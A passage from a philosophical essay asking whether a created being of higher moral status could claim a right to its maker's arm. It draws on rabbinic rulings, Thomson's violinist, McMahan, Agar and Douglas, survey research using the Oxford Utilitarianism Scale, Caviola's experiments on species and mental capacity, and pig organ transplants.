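These rulings fit the graded right that Douglas and his colleagues describe, since the court allowed a needle but refused the surgery. They give little support to a patient who wants someone's arm. The vaccine was meant to stop Jacobson from infecting others, and the blood test was meant to show whether a driver had endangered them. Neither gave part of one person's body to another. A state could consistently require vaccination without forcing Shimp to donate, on the grounds that it may stop people from endangering others but may not use their bodies to supply others.

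### Whose blood is redder

In every ruling described here, the judges or rabbis either assumed the parties were equals or, in the pregnancy cases, considered whether a fetus counted for as much as a person already born. None of them had to decide a case about a being that ranked above a person, but some of their reasons depend on equality more than others do.

In the Talmud, a governor orders a man to kill someone or be killed himself. The man consults the rabbi Rava, who says he must die rather than kill, and asks what makes him think his blood is redder than the other man's. Radbaz similarly asked why the threatened man's blood should be redder than that of the man who might bleed to death from the amputation. According to Linzer, the principle is that nobody can know objectively whose life is more valuable. If everyone agreed that a being was a supra-person, its blood would be redder in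 this sense, and this part of Radbaz's answer would fail.

Halperin reports a different basis for the related rule that nobody may kill one person to save several. Some Jewish scholars hold that each human life has infinite value, so two lives are not worth more than one, just as a two-metre line has no more points than a one-metre line. If the maker's life has infinite value, it is less obvious that a greater being's life could be worth more. The comparison does not rule out that possibility, since mathematicians recognise infinities of different sizes. The argument also concerns the value of lives, not of body parts such as an arm.

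One rabbinic opinion explains Resh Lakish's courage by saying that a person may endanger himself to save a great scholar, but not to save just anyone. The scholar still has no claim on the rescuer. On this view, nobody could have complained if Resh Lakish had stayed at home, and nobody could have forced him to go to the kidnappers. Neither Radbaz, in his answer about the Sabbath, nor Flaherty, in his objection to forcible extraction, mentions how much the person in need is worth.

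## What surveys and donation records show

Arguments about moral status and the body often rely on a claim about what everyone thinks. Judith Jarvis Thomson expected readers to find the hospital director's conclusion outrageous, and Radbaz found it inconceivable that a man should have to let someone cut off his hand. Psychologists can check how many people share such reactions, but not whether the reactions are right, because most people could be wrong about what they owe one another. Donation records have the same limit, since they show only what people were willing to give.

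*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways surveys can still bear on the arguments. If people reach a verdict because of something nearly everyone considers morally irrelevant, the verdict is weaker evidence than it seemed. When a philosopher claims that a principle lies behind a common belief, an experiment may show that the people who hold the belief don't follow the principle.

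### Whether people think they must give a leg or a kidney

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures how closely people's moral views match utilitarianism, includes two statements about giving up part of one's body. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, developed the scale with advice from eleven philosophers, including Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan. According to the first statement, someone who can save another person's life in an emergency only by sacrificing their own leg is "morally required to make this sacrifice". According to the second, people "should feel obliged" to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure, since a person needs only one to be healthy. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly agree).

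The two statements are hard to compare because the kidney statement includes an argument for its own conclusion, and because feeling obliged may be less than being required. Even if more people agreed with the kidney statement, that would not prove they cared more about keeping their legs.

Both statements are among five that measure what Kahane and his colleagues call "impartial beneficence", a commitment to promoting everyone's good equally, even at great personal sacrifice. The other three are that people should care about everyone on the planet equally, that failing to help someone is as bad as harming them, and that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could greatly help others. Four more statements measure acceptance of "instrumental harm", harming innocent people for the greater good. One is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would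 kill hundreds.

Among 960 people who took the survey online, the average score for impartial beneficence was 3.75, slightly on the side of disagreement. About 39% scored above 4, but only 16% scored 5 or more. A second sample of 282 people averaged 3.65. Each person's score combines all five statements, so someone could score above 4 by agreeing strongly about money while rejecting the duty to give a leg. The results give only modest support to the common assumption that most people do not think morality demands such large sacrifices. They also suggest that more people sympathise with the demanding view than philosophers sometimes imply.

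### Requiring a sacrifice and forcing one

The scale is more useful for showing whether people who think a person must make sacrifices also think others may impose them. Kahane and colleagues found that the correlation between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm was 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in the second, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two scores rise together exactly. Knowing that a man thinks he should give up his leg for a stranger therefore barely helps predict whether he would let surgeons take someone else's.

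Of the 282 people in the second sample, 118 scored low on both the beneficence and the harm statements, and 50 scored high on both. Another 47 scored high only on harm, and 67 only on beneficence. The views of this last group were rather like those of Judge Flaherty, who in *McFall v. Shimp* condemned Shimp for refusing to give his marrow but would not let anyone take it. People with more empathic concern for others also tended to score higher on beneficence and lower on harm. Such concern might make someone willing to give an arm but horrified at the idea of surgeons taking one by force.

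The researchers also surveyed 81 people who worked in moral philosophy, over half of them graduate students, and found a correlation of 0.75. Utilitarians accept both duties to make sacrifices and permissions to impose them, because they think both produce better results, while many of their opponents reject both. But the researchers had deliberately approached institutes that leaned towards utilitarianism and others that leaned against it, and including people from both extremes would tend to raise the correlation.

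It is consistent to hold that the maker must give her arm and that nobody may take it, so a utilitarian would be wrong to infer that the philosophers have thought more consistently than the public. The public's answers support treating whether she must give it and whether others may take it as separate issues.

### Results in other countries

Researchers have used the scale well beyond its original English-speaking samples. Pascual-Soler, Berrios-Riquelme and colleagues (2025), in *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, gave a Spanish version to 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia and found the same two dimensions in all three countries. Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues, in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*, examined the structure of many more translations. According to Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of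 the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, most validated translations preserve the division into beneficence and harm. But in some languages the statements group differently, which could be due to poor translation or real cultural differences.

These studies mainly test whether the statements measure the same two attitudes in each language. The statements could do so perfectly even in a country where nearly everyone rejected the duty to give a leg.

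Ambrasė and her colleagues also compared 378 Germans surveyed in 2019 with 348 surveyed after the Covid-19 pandemic. The second group agreed less with impartial beneficence. This is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, because the two groups contained different people, and the views of 39 others whom the researchers questioned both during and after the pandemic stayed stable.

### Humans and animals with greater minds

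The leg and kidney statements are about people helping other people. Caviola and colleagues ran six online experiments with Americans to find out how much mental capacity matters across species. About 1,900 participants passed the attention and comprehension checks.

In the first experiment, 250 people read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans, each with one of two levels of mental capacity. At the higher level, both had some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and the ability to make simple plans. The researchers stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same capacities, and that all could suffer equally. The participants then imagined that two individuals had a lethal disease and there was medicine for only one. When both were at the higher level, 78% favoured the human. When only the chimpanzee was at the higher level, 66% still favoured the human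 and 13.6% favoured the chimpanzee.

The second experiment comes closer to the case of a supra-person. Its 253 participants read that scientists might one day use technology to enhance the minds of chimpanzees, much as in Agar's example of the altered sheep. They then chose between humans and chimpanzees whose capacities matched an ordinary animal's, matched an ordinary human's, or exceeded the human level.

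| Who has the greater capacities | Favoured the human | Favoured neither | Favoured the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| The chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

When the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, 70% favoured the human, so being human mattered a great deal. Mental capacity also had a large separate effect. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, about nine times as many people favoured it as when the two were equal, and the share who favoured the human was no longer reliably above half.

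The last row combines each participant's answers to three choices, only one of which set a chimpanzee with above-human capacities against an ordinary human. In the other two, the human's mind was at the level of an ordinary animal's. Some of the 28.9% may have favoured the chimpanzee mainly because the human in those two choices had such limited capacities, so the figure doesn't show how many people would favour a supra-person over an ordinary human.

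The participants also chose between pairs of humans. Just over half, 51.4%, tended to favour the human with greater capacities, and 47.4% favoured neither. This does not necessarily contradict Buchanan's assumption that all persons have the same moral status, because the researchers again averaged three answers. Someone who treated an ordinary human and an enhanced one as equals, but leaned towards either of them over a human with an animal's capacities, would still count among the 51.4%. Buchanan could accept that person's answers about ordinary and enhanced humans. In the first experiment, which included no enhanced humans, 67.2% favoured neither.

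Even a clear preference for the enhanced human would not show that people thought she had higher status, because they might have thought only that she would lose more by dying. Caviola and his colleagues use "value" to cover several reasons for giving someone priority, so their results can't separate the two factors in Kagan's formula.

### Typical members of a species

Some philosophers hold that a man who can't reason still has full moral status because humans typically can. To test whether ordinary people think this way, the researchers invented an extraterrestrial species called Atlans. Some participants read that typical Atlans had minds as advanced as ours, and others read that they had minds like those of monkeys. In both versions, a few Atlans were exceptions.

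People gave Atlans from the advanced species no measurably higher priority than Atlans from the basic one, although they should have if they followed the principle. About 55% favoured humans over Atlans from the advanced species, and about 60% favoured humans over Atlans from the basic one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An individual's capacities mattered more. When an advanced Atlan from the advanced species and a human with basic capacities needed help at the same time, the average answer was to flip a coin.

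The researchers rightly say that this does not refute the principle as a claim about ethics. It does weaken any argument that the principle must be right because it explains what people already believe. This affects Patrick Lee's view less, because he derives rights from a being's rational nature and does not need to claim that most people reason this way.

Participants also favored humans over monkeys much more strongly than they favored humans over Atlans with the same capacities. Participants in a later experiment judged typical monkeys and typical Atlans to be about equally intelligent and about equally similar to humans, but considered the monkeys more like animals. Caviola and his colleagues tentatively suggest that people may have a specific bias against animals. If they do, they might treat a created being with a vast mind better than a chimpanzee with the same mind. They might also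 have a separate bias against things that people make, but the experiments could not reveal one because none of the beings was artificial.

### Favouring one's own kind

A human who saves another human might be acting out of loyalty rather than judging that humans rank higher. The researchers separated these explanations by varying who did the rescuing. They asked 214 people to consider humans, Atlans and a second extraterrestrial species, the Bredlans, all with equally advanced minds.

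When a human rescuer had to choose between a human and an Atlan, 55.8% thought the rescuer should save the human. When the rescuer was an Atlan, 40.1% thought it should save the Atlan, and only 13.6% thought it should save the human. Many participants therefore accepted that other species, like humans, may favor their own kind. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a Bredlan, neither of them its own kind, 71.8% said it should flip a coin, 18.2% said it should save the human, and 10.0% said it should save the Bredlan.

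Most of these participants apparently did not think that humans ranked above other beings with equally advanced minds. A small group leaned towards humans even when the rescuer had no tie to them. The researchers had expected this tendency to be stronger among religious people, since some traditions give humanity a special place in the universe, but they found no connection with religion.

The results suggest caution about asking humans to judge between a maker and a being she made. People who sided with the maker might be expressing solidarity with another human, while an impartial judge from another species might treat the two as equals. Developmental evidence raises a similar problem. Caviola and his colleagues mention research in which young children also favoured humans over animals, but much less strongly than adults did. Adults may have learned something true about what matters, or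 absorbed the attitudes of societies that farm animals. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, consider whether learning where such intuitions come from could undermine them.

### Helping and harming

In the final experiment, some of the 249 participants decided whom to help, and others decided whether to harm a non-human to help a human. Of those deciding whom to help, 63.3% favoured the human over the Atlan, but only 35.1% of those deciding whether to harm were willing to harm the Atlan for the human's sake. For monkeys, the figures were 81.8% and 57%.

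Many people thus seem unwilling to harm even a being they would not choose to save. This fits the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and it suggests that ranking one being above another need not settle whether anyone may injure the lower one. However, the researchers note that participants deciding whom to help had to act either way, while those who chose not to harm the Atlan could do nothing. Some participants may have preferred inaction.

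The experiment also did not test the choice that most concerns the maker, which is whether to harm a human for the sake of a non-human with a greater mind. Participants only decided whether to harm a non-human for a human. If people protect an Atlan from harm even though they would save a human first, it would be surprising if they protected a human less, but researchers would have to ask them to find out.

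### People who give

People's answers on a questionnaire may differ from what they do. Ambrasė and colleagues cite earlier research in which general moral beliefs were only weakly connected with behaviour. Someone might agree that she should donate a kidney but never contact a hospital, and another person might donate one without believing that he had to.

Kahane and colleagues review studies which found that people who give a kidney to a stranger are better than others at recognising fear in faces and have a larger right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to fear. These donors also report more empathic concern, and their willingness to help declines less as the recipient becomes more distant from them. Ambrasė and her colleagues mention an American study in which extraordinary altruists strongly endorsed impartial beneficence. This makes it more likely that donors act on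 their beliefs, though some may have formed those beliefs after they donated.

The rarity of such gifts doesn't necessarily show that hardly anyone recognises a duty to make them, since people also give much less money than a demanding morality would require. Kahane and his colleagues put the median charitable gift in the United Kingdom at £168 a year, when the median salary was about £27,000. Many members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, pledge at least 10% of their income. On that salary, 10% would be £2,700, or about sixteen times the median gift. Giving money doesn't require surgery, so a special concern for the body can't be the whole reason why people give so little.

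Failing to donate also doesn't show that someone has considered a duty to donate and rejected it. A man may never have thought of donating, may fear the operation, or may be keeping his spare kidney in case his son needs it. Even if he does reject the duty, he could be mistaken, just as claiming false expenses is wrong even if everyone in the office does it.

The rarity of kidney donation matters more to someone who thinks moral rules must be ones ordinary people can live by. A rule that nearly everyone would break with little guilt might do little good and make people take other rules less seriously. Kagan would answer that this is a reason not to teach the rule or blame people for keeping their kidneys, but that it doesn't settle what they ought to do.

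Most healthy people could also be right to keep both kidneys for a simpler reason, which is that far fewer people need a kidney than could give one. Even if the healthy shared a duty to supply every patient, most of them would never have to donate. Each could reasonably ask why she should donate rather than someone else, but the maker can't, because nobody else's tissue will save the being.

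## Whether higher status would override a person's right to their body

If a created being ranked above its maker, it could claim that rescuers should save it first, that its maker must give it her arm, and that surgeons may take the arm if she refuses. These claims are increasingly demanding. A lifeguard who chooses which of two drowning men to save gives up nothing of his own. A maker who donates her arm gives up part of her body, and one whose arm surgeons take by force also loses her say in what happens to her body. The being's higher status might therefore entitle it to be rescued first without entitling it to anyone's arm.

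### Being rescued first

Clarke and Savulescu argue that a rescuer who must choose between a person and a being that might have higher status should save the being. In their example, a human and a being with far greater mental capacities will both die unless someone helps, and the rescuer can save only one. If he knew that the being had higher status, he would have to save it, other things being equal. But he knows only that its status is either higher than the human's or equal to it.

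| | The being ranks higher | The two are equals |
|---|---|---|
| He saves the being | Right | Permissible |
| He saves the human | Wrong | Permissible |

Clarke and Savulescu conclude that the rescuer should save the being, because doing so is never wrong, while saving the human might be. He doesn't have to estimate how likely the being is to have higher moral status, because even a tiny chance is enough reason to save it when the choices are otherwise equal.

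This works only if the table lists every possibility. Gray thinks radically enhanced beings would rank below ordinary humans, and a machine that seemed to have a vast mind might feel nothing. If the being might rank lower, saving it could be wrong too, and the rescuer would have to compare the probabilities. He would also have to compare them if rescuers owe equals an equal chance, because always saving the being would then be unfair to the human if the two were equals. Many of the people surveyed by Caviola and his colleagues seemed to think rescuers do owe this, since they wanted a neutral rescuer to flip a coin. That unfairness would be less serious than leaving a higher being to die, so the rescuer should probably still save the being unless it was very unlikely to rank higher.

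In a note, Clarke and Savulescu allow that people may sometimes favour members of their own group, even those with lower status. A mother could then save her drowning son rather than a drowning supra-person. A lifeguard with no tie to either swimmer could not justify the same choice this way, unless belonging to the same species counts as a tie.

The being might have a claim to be rescued first even if it had no higher moral status than anyone else. Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, points out that stronger interests can take priority even among equals, and a supra-person with centuries of rich life ahead of it could have the stronger interest in being saved. Its claim to be rescued first is fairly secure because it can rest on either status or interests, and the rescuer loses nothing by honouring it.

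If the argument from uncertainty also required the maker to give up her arm, it would turn every possible duty into an actual one. The argument would be that she can be sure she wrongs nobody by giving the arm, but might wrong the being by keeping it. By the same reasoning, a man who doubts that he must give most of his income to the poor would have to give it, however unlikely he thought the duty was, because he can be fairly sure that giving it would not be wrong. Someone who found Kagan's arguments about limbs unconvincing, but could not rule them out, would have to put his arm into a machine to save a stranger who was plainly his equal.

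The argument fails in these cases because the choices are no longer equal in other respects. The lifeguard is no worse off whichever swimmer he saves, so a tiny chance of doing wrong can decide the matter. The maker would lose an arm, and a tiny chance of doing wrong is not a good enough reason for that. She needs to know how likely it is that she has a duty to give it and how bad it would be to breach that duty. The surgeons can't use the argument at all, because they might do wrong either way, by letting a higher being die if they leave her alone or by committing a terrible assault if they operate.

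### Giving an arm to a higher being

Scheffler's prerogative lets the maker give her own losses extra weight, *M*, when she decides whether to help. We can extend his rule by giving the gain to the other being a status weight, *w*, as in Kagan's formula. For a person *w* is 1, and for a supra-person it is more than 1. The rule becomes:

A person must make a sacrifice if *w* × the gain to the other being is greater than *M* × the cost to herself.

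Suppose, as before, that saving a life counts as 100, losing an arm counts as 20 and *M* is 10, so the maker may count her arm as 200. Saving a being with the status of a person counts as 100, so she may refuse, but saving one with three times that status counts as 300, so she must give the arm. The change comes when the being's status relative to a person's is *w* = *M* × cost ÷ gain, which here is 10 × 20 ÷ 100 = 2.

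| What she would lose | Cost | *M* × cost | She must give it if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm | 20 | 200 | 2 |
| Both arms | 40 | 400 | 4 |
| Her life | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

The last row is alarming because, if status can rise without limit, there could be a being for which any ordinary person would have to die. Someone who wants to keep the rule could deny that *w* can get so large, or hold that nobody ever has to accept certain losses, a possibility Scheffler left open.

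Higher status is only one of several things that could create the duty. A being with a *w* of 1 and three times as much to lose as a person would also have a gain of 300. The result would be the same if making the being tripled the strength of its maker's duty to it. So if someone accepts a prerogative of this kind, denying that supra-persons are possible is not enough to show that the maker may keep her arm.

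The rule also lets the maker account for her doubts about the being's status. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that *w* is 3 and an 80% chance that it is 1. The average is 1.4, which makes the gain 140, so she may refuse. With these numbers, she would owe the being an arm only if she thought it more likely than not to have triple status. Averaging is only one way of acting under moral uncertainty, but it avoids the absurd result that any chance of a duty is enough to bind her.

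The best reason to include *w* in the rule comes from cases involving beings with lower status. Many people think a man must lose a finger to save a child, but hardly anyone thinks he must lose one to save a mouse. The mouse has less to lose, but its lower status also seems to matter. If a recipient's status affects what people must give up for beings below persons, it would be odd for status to stop mattering for beings above them.

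Thomson's violinist argument suggests that higher status would not override a person's right to their body. The woman may unplug the violinist because she never gave him a right to use her kidneys, and that reason does not depend on his moral status. If doctors discovered that he was a supra-person, his death might be a greater loss, but she still would not have given him the right. As McMahan explains in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, the argument is supposed to show that a fetus could be as inviolable as any adult and still have no protection against being expelled from someone else's body. If inviolability includes no right to use another person's body, a higher degree of inviolability need not include one either.

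McMahan rejects Thomson's argument because of what it implies about injuries before birth. Suppose a pregnant woman is permitted to have an abortion to protect an important interest, but could protect it equally well by doing something that would leave the fetus with occasional moderate pain in a life still well worth living. The injury would be better for the fetus than death. If the fetus has no right to be in her body, it seems that she would not wrong it by injuring it, since the injury would be a condition of staying there. McMahan thinks nobody can reasonably accept this. In his view, abortion frustrates only the weak interests the fetus has at the time, while the injury would frustrate the strong interests of the adult it would become. He concludes that a defence of abortion must appeal to the nature and status of the fetus after all.

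This is a serious objection to the idea that people who depend on someone's body must accept whatever she does to them. But the maker does nothing to the being, and her refusal leaves it as ill as it was before. To justify refusing, she needs only Thomson's narrower claim that nobody gains a right to another person's body just by needing it, and McMahan's example does not affect that claim.

Thomson's view and the weighted rule also conflict less than they seem to. Thomson denies that the violinist has a right to the woman's kidneys, but she thinks the woman ought to let him stay if he needs only an hour. If he were a supra-person, decency might require her to let him stay for a week. The being's status could likewise increase what its maker ought to give up without giving the being a right to any of it. If its *w* were 3, the maker might do wrong by refusing to give it her arm, though she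 would still have the right to refuse.

### How many lives could justify taking it

Judge Flaherty drew a similar line in *McFall v. Shimp* when he condemned Shimp's refusal but would not force him to give marrow. *Health policy and innocent threats* considers taking a kidney from an unwilling person, whose health would hardly suffer, to save someone else's life. A policy of putting health first would favour this, but such a policy may be wrong, because an act can violate the victim's rights even if it does far more good than harm.

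Most people nevertheless accept that rights have limits. McMahan argues that no important prohibition can be absolute. If torture were wrong whatever the consequences, there would have to be a mildest act that counted as torture and a slightly milder act that did not. The milder act could be permissible to prevent a catastrophe, while the mildest torture would be forbidden even to prevent a far worse catastrophe. He thinks it would be arbitrary for such a trivial difference to matter so much. He concludes that everyone is violable, but to very different degrees.

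Philosophers call the rare circumstances in which people may sacrifice a person "supreme emergencies". In Agar's example, a few workers at a nuclear power plant have to die to stop its reactor from destroying a nearby town. McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that people may kill one innocent person only if nothing else would stop others from murdering about 1,000 innocent people. It might then be permissible to kill the same person to save only 900 or 950 supra-persons. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or 2,000 ordinary people.

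These numbers would give the maker a great deal of protection. If saving 900 supra-persons is as good a reason to kill someone as saving 1,000 persons, each supra-person counts for only about 1.1 persons. Even if each counted for three, killing her would be justified only if it saved at least 334 supra-persons. Losing an arm is less serious. If taking one is a fifth as hard to justify as killing, it would have to save 200 persons, or 67 supra-persons with triple status. Saving a single being would justify taking her arm only if that being had at least 200 times the status of a person. Someone who thought that surgeons could seize a stranger's arm to save ten people would set the figure at only ten times. So the maker's safety depends at least as much on how strong the right to bodily integrity is among equals as on how high the being's status is.

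McMahan's example also combines higher status with stronger interests. He assumes that supra-persons would have a much greater capacity for well-being than humans and live much longer. Saving 900 of them might be enough because each would lose more by dying, whatever their status. To show what status adds, he would need an example in which the supra-persons had no more to lose than the people they were competing with.

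Like Buchanan, McMahan also doubts that having more of the usual human capacities would make it harder to justify sacrificing someone. But he suggests that enhancement might produce new capacities, as evolution did when animal minds developed into human ones. Many people believe that humans rank above animals because humans have free will that earlier events do not determine. Perhaps humans are wrong to think they have it, but supra-persons would have it. Supra-persons might also be able to experience other people's feelings directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, but he still suspects that the view that all humans are level with supra-persons, and all animals are below both, is "too congenial to be true".

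### Supreme opportunities

Agar thinks supreme emergencies are too rare to be the main danger. He worries more about "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit rather than prevent a great harm. People constantly treat animals this way, for example when they eat them or infect them in medical experiments, but they do not treat one another this way. Strict rules limit what researchers may do to human subjects, even when breaking them would produce great benefits.

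Agar offers two explanations for this protection. Persons might have it because of something about themselves, such as their capacity for practical reason. They would then keep it if someone created supra-persons, because that would not make anyone less able to reason. Alternatively, persons might have it because no being involved has a higher status. They would then lose it if someone created supra-persons, who could use them in research as persons now use monkeys. Humans might make especially good subjects because they would be closely related to the supra-persons who descended from them. Agar adds that greater minds would probably find uses for human bodies that no human can think of, as humans found uses for many things that apes ignore.

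Agar favours the explanation based on rank because it fits how people treat beings with lower status. People feed carrots to rabbits and perform painful experiments on rhesus monkeys to treat human diseases. In both cases, it seems acceptable to sacrifice something with lower status to benefit something with higher status. He expects the same to be true of persons and supra-persons.

But rank alone does not explain how people treat animals. Suppose vets infect one wild sheep to test a vaccine that will protect other wild sheep. Most people who accept any animal research would accept this, but they would not accept infecting an unwilling man to protect other people. In both cases the victim ranks as high as anyone who benefits, so the man must be protected at least partly because of what he is.

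Agar could answer that practical reason protects persons only from being used for the benefit of their equals. He says Kant's conclusions about the incomparable value of persons could all be true as long as no higher beings are involved. But his examples do not support this limit. Neither carrots nor monkeys have practical reason, or at least not to the degree that persons do, so our treatment of them does not show how a superior may treat a being that has it. No one has observed such a case. Agar's induction is therefore much weaker here than he suggests, and the view that persons keep their protection seems more likely to be right.

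Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in supreme emergencies. Agar replied that the known differences are large. The gap between carrots and rabbits affects almost everything people may do to them, and so does the gap between monkeys and humans. He also pointed out that in a language school with only a few levels, each class usually learns very different things from the one below. This is some reason to expect a large gap, but a school chooses how many levels to have, and nothing similar limits how close two moral statuses could be.

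### The argument from pig organs

Since 2022, surgeons have transplanted hearts and kidneys from genetically modified pigs into living patients. They kill a healthy pig to give a person a chance of living longer, and many people think this is permissible because people have a higher status than pigs. If that is right, and if a supra-person ranked as far above people as people rank above pigs, it seems permissible for surgeons to kill a healthy person for the supra-person's sake. Taking a person's arm would then be easy to justify. Clarke and Savulescu's comparison with sheep uses the same reasoning.

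Pig transplants are a good test because the patient's need is so serious. McMahan considers the extra pleasure people get from eating meat trivial, but saving lives one of the most important aims anyone can have. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill a pig for food might still accept killing one for a heart transplant.

One reply is that surgeons may take the pig's heart because of what the pig lacks, whoever the patient is. A pig cannot understand the request, agree to it or explain why it refuses. The maker can do all these things, however clever the patient is. Chimeras with both human and great-ape cells, in which scientists might one day grow human organs, fall between the pig and the maker. *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs* replies to Shaw and colleagues, who could find no clear answer in accounts that base moral status on mental capacities. It lists the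 capacities that philosophers commonly associate with persons, including rationality, self-awareness, language and moral agency. The more of these a chimera had, the harder it would be to defend killing it, even if the patient were the same, which helps to show that the donor's own capacities matter.

People also do not generally believe that a being with a greater mind is entitled to the organs of one with a lesser mind. McMahan observes that most people would allow surgeons to kill an adult chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human. But nobody would suggest killing a human with lower mental capacities than the chimpanzee, even to save several people. If something other than his mental capacities protects this human, it may protect the maker too. McMahan warns that appealing to species membership would not help her. Supra-persons might be a different species, and if species can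 affect status, theirs might rank higher.

McMahan thinks nobody has yet explained why people may sacrifice chimpanzees but not humans with similar minds. Anyone who can't explain the difference may have to give up one of these two beliefs. If they decide that animals have more protection than people usually think, they can reject pig organ transplants and keep the maker's right to their body. If they decide that some humans have less protection, the argument from pig organs becomes much stronger. Most people would find this second conclusion harder to accept than giving up pig heart transplants.

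In a note, Clarke and Savulescu also raise the possibility that supra-persons could treat human status as having an absolute value, so that their own superiority would make no difference to how they may treat humans. A general may not take a private's kidney, because his rank gives him authority over the private's duties but not over the private's body. If moral status works like this, a supra-person could have a stronger claim to be rescued and still have no more right than anyone else to cut into a person's body.

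### Whether losing some protection would leave persons worse off

Even if supra-persons did weaken people's protection, people might not be worse off overall. Douglas calls becoming more liable to permissible harm a "meta-harm", but the harm itself may never follow. If surgeons could once permissibly sacrifice a person only to save at least 1,000 persons, but can now do so to save 900 supra-persons, that person has lost some protection. Yet such an emergency may never happen in his lifetime.

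*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015) gives an example from politics. People usually think adults have the right to set up democratic institutions that children may not take part in and that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Far more capable beings might similarly have the right to replace human institutions with ones too complicated for ordinary adults, who would then lose their part in government without being wronged.

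Someone who suffers a loss of this kind may also gain from the change that caused it. Douglas counts a harm as compensated if the same person receives enough benefits to be no worse off overall. Enhanced people might speed up science, make goods cheaper and help to prevent pandemics and climate change, and ordinary people would share in some of these benefits. Suppose a man's yearly risk of being lawfully sacrificed rose from zero to one in ten million, while new medicines cut his yearly risk of dying from disease by one in a thousand. He would be much safer overall, though less protected from other people. Agar and Douglas disagree about whether ordinary people could expect enough benefits to compensate them.

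The man could still object to the change by comparing himself to a woman in a country where husbands may lawfully beat their wives. She has a complaint even if her husband never beats her, because she depends on his good will. But the law that exposes her is unjust, whereas the loss Douglas describes would follow from what morality permits. It would be strange for the man to complain of being exposed to treatment that is morally permissible. If he has a complaint, it is the one Agar described, against whoever chose to create the supra-persons.

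Benefits to persons in general would also not compensate the maker for losing her arm. If the being's discoveries had already cured her of a fatal disease, she might still be better off than if she had never made the being. But if they had cured only her neighbours, she would have lost an arm for other people's benefit. Douglas's argument is therefore much weaker as a reply to the maker than as a reply to the fear that supra-persons would make humanity worse off.

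### Whether she may resist

Even if surgeons would be justified in taking the maker's arm, perhaps because it would save thousands of supra-persons, she may have no duty to give it. Her prerogative may let her give her own loss enough extra weight to remove any such duty, while the surgeons have no special reason to favour her. If so, she could at least hide or run away, which is only a more strenuous way of refusing.

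Fighting the surgeons is harder to justify. *Health policy and innocent threats* discusses a classic case in which a villain throws an unwilling person at a potential victim. The thrown person is an "innocent threat" because he endangers her without being responsible for the danger. Philosophers disagree about whether she may harm him in self-defence. If she may, self-defence is sometimes permissible against people who have done nothing wrong, so the surgeons cannot object to the maker's resistance merely because they are acting rightly.

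But violent resistance is harder to justify against the surgeons than against the thrown man, because stopping him harms only him, while stopping them also lets thousands of others die. The maker's prerogative is a reason for her not to give up her arm, but as Kagan showed with the rich uncle, a prerogative that also permitted killing would permit far too much. She might push a surgeon away and lock the door, but stabbing him would be much harder to defend. Killing the patients so that nobody had a reason to take her arm would be harder still to defend, because they are lying ill in bed and do not threaten her.

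A friend who wanted to help her hide could not appeal to her prerogative, because the arm would not be his. He would have to ask whether friendship was a good enough reason to let so many beings die.

All this assumes that the surgeons are justified in taking the arm. They are not justified if only one being needs it and the maker has her protection because of what she is. She may then fight them off as she would any other attackers, and her friend may help her, no matter how high the patient's moral status is.
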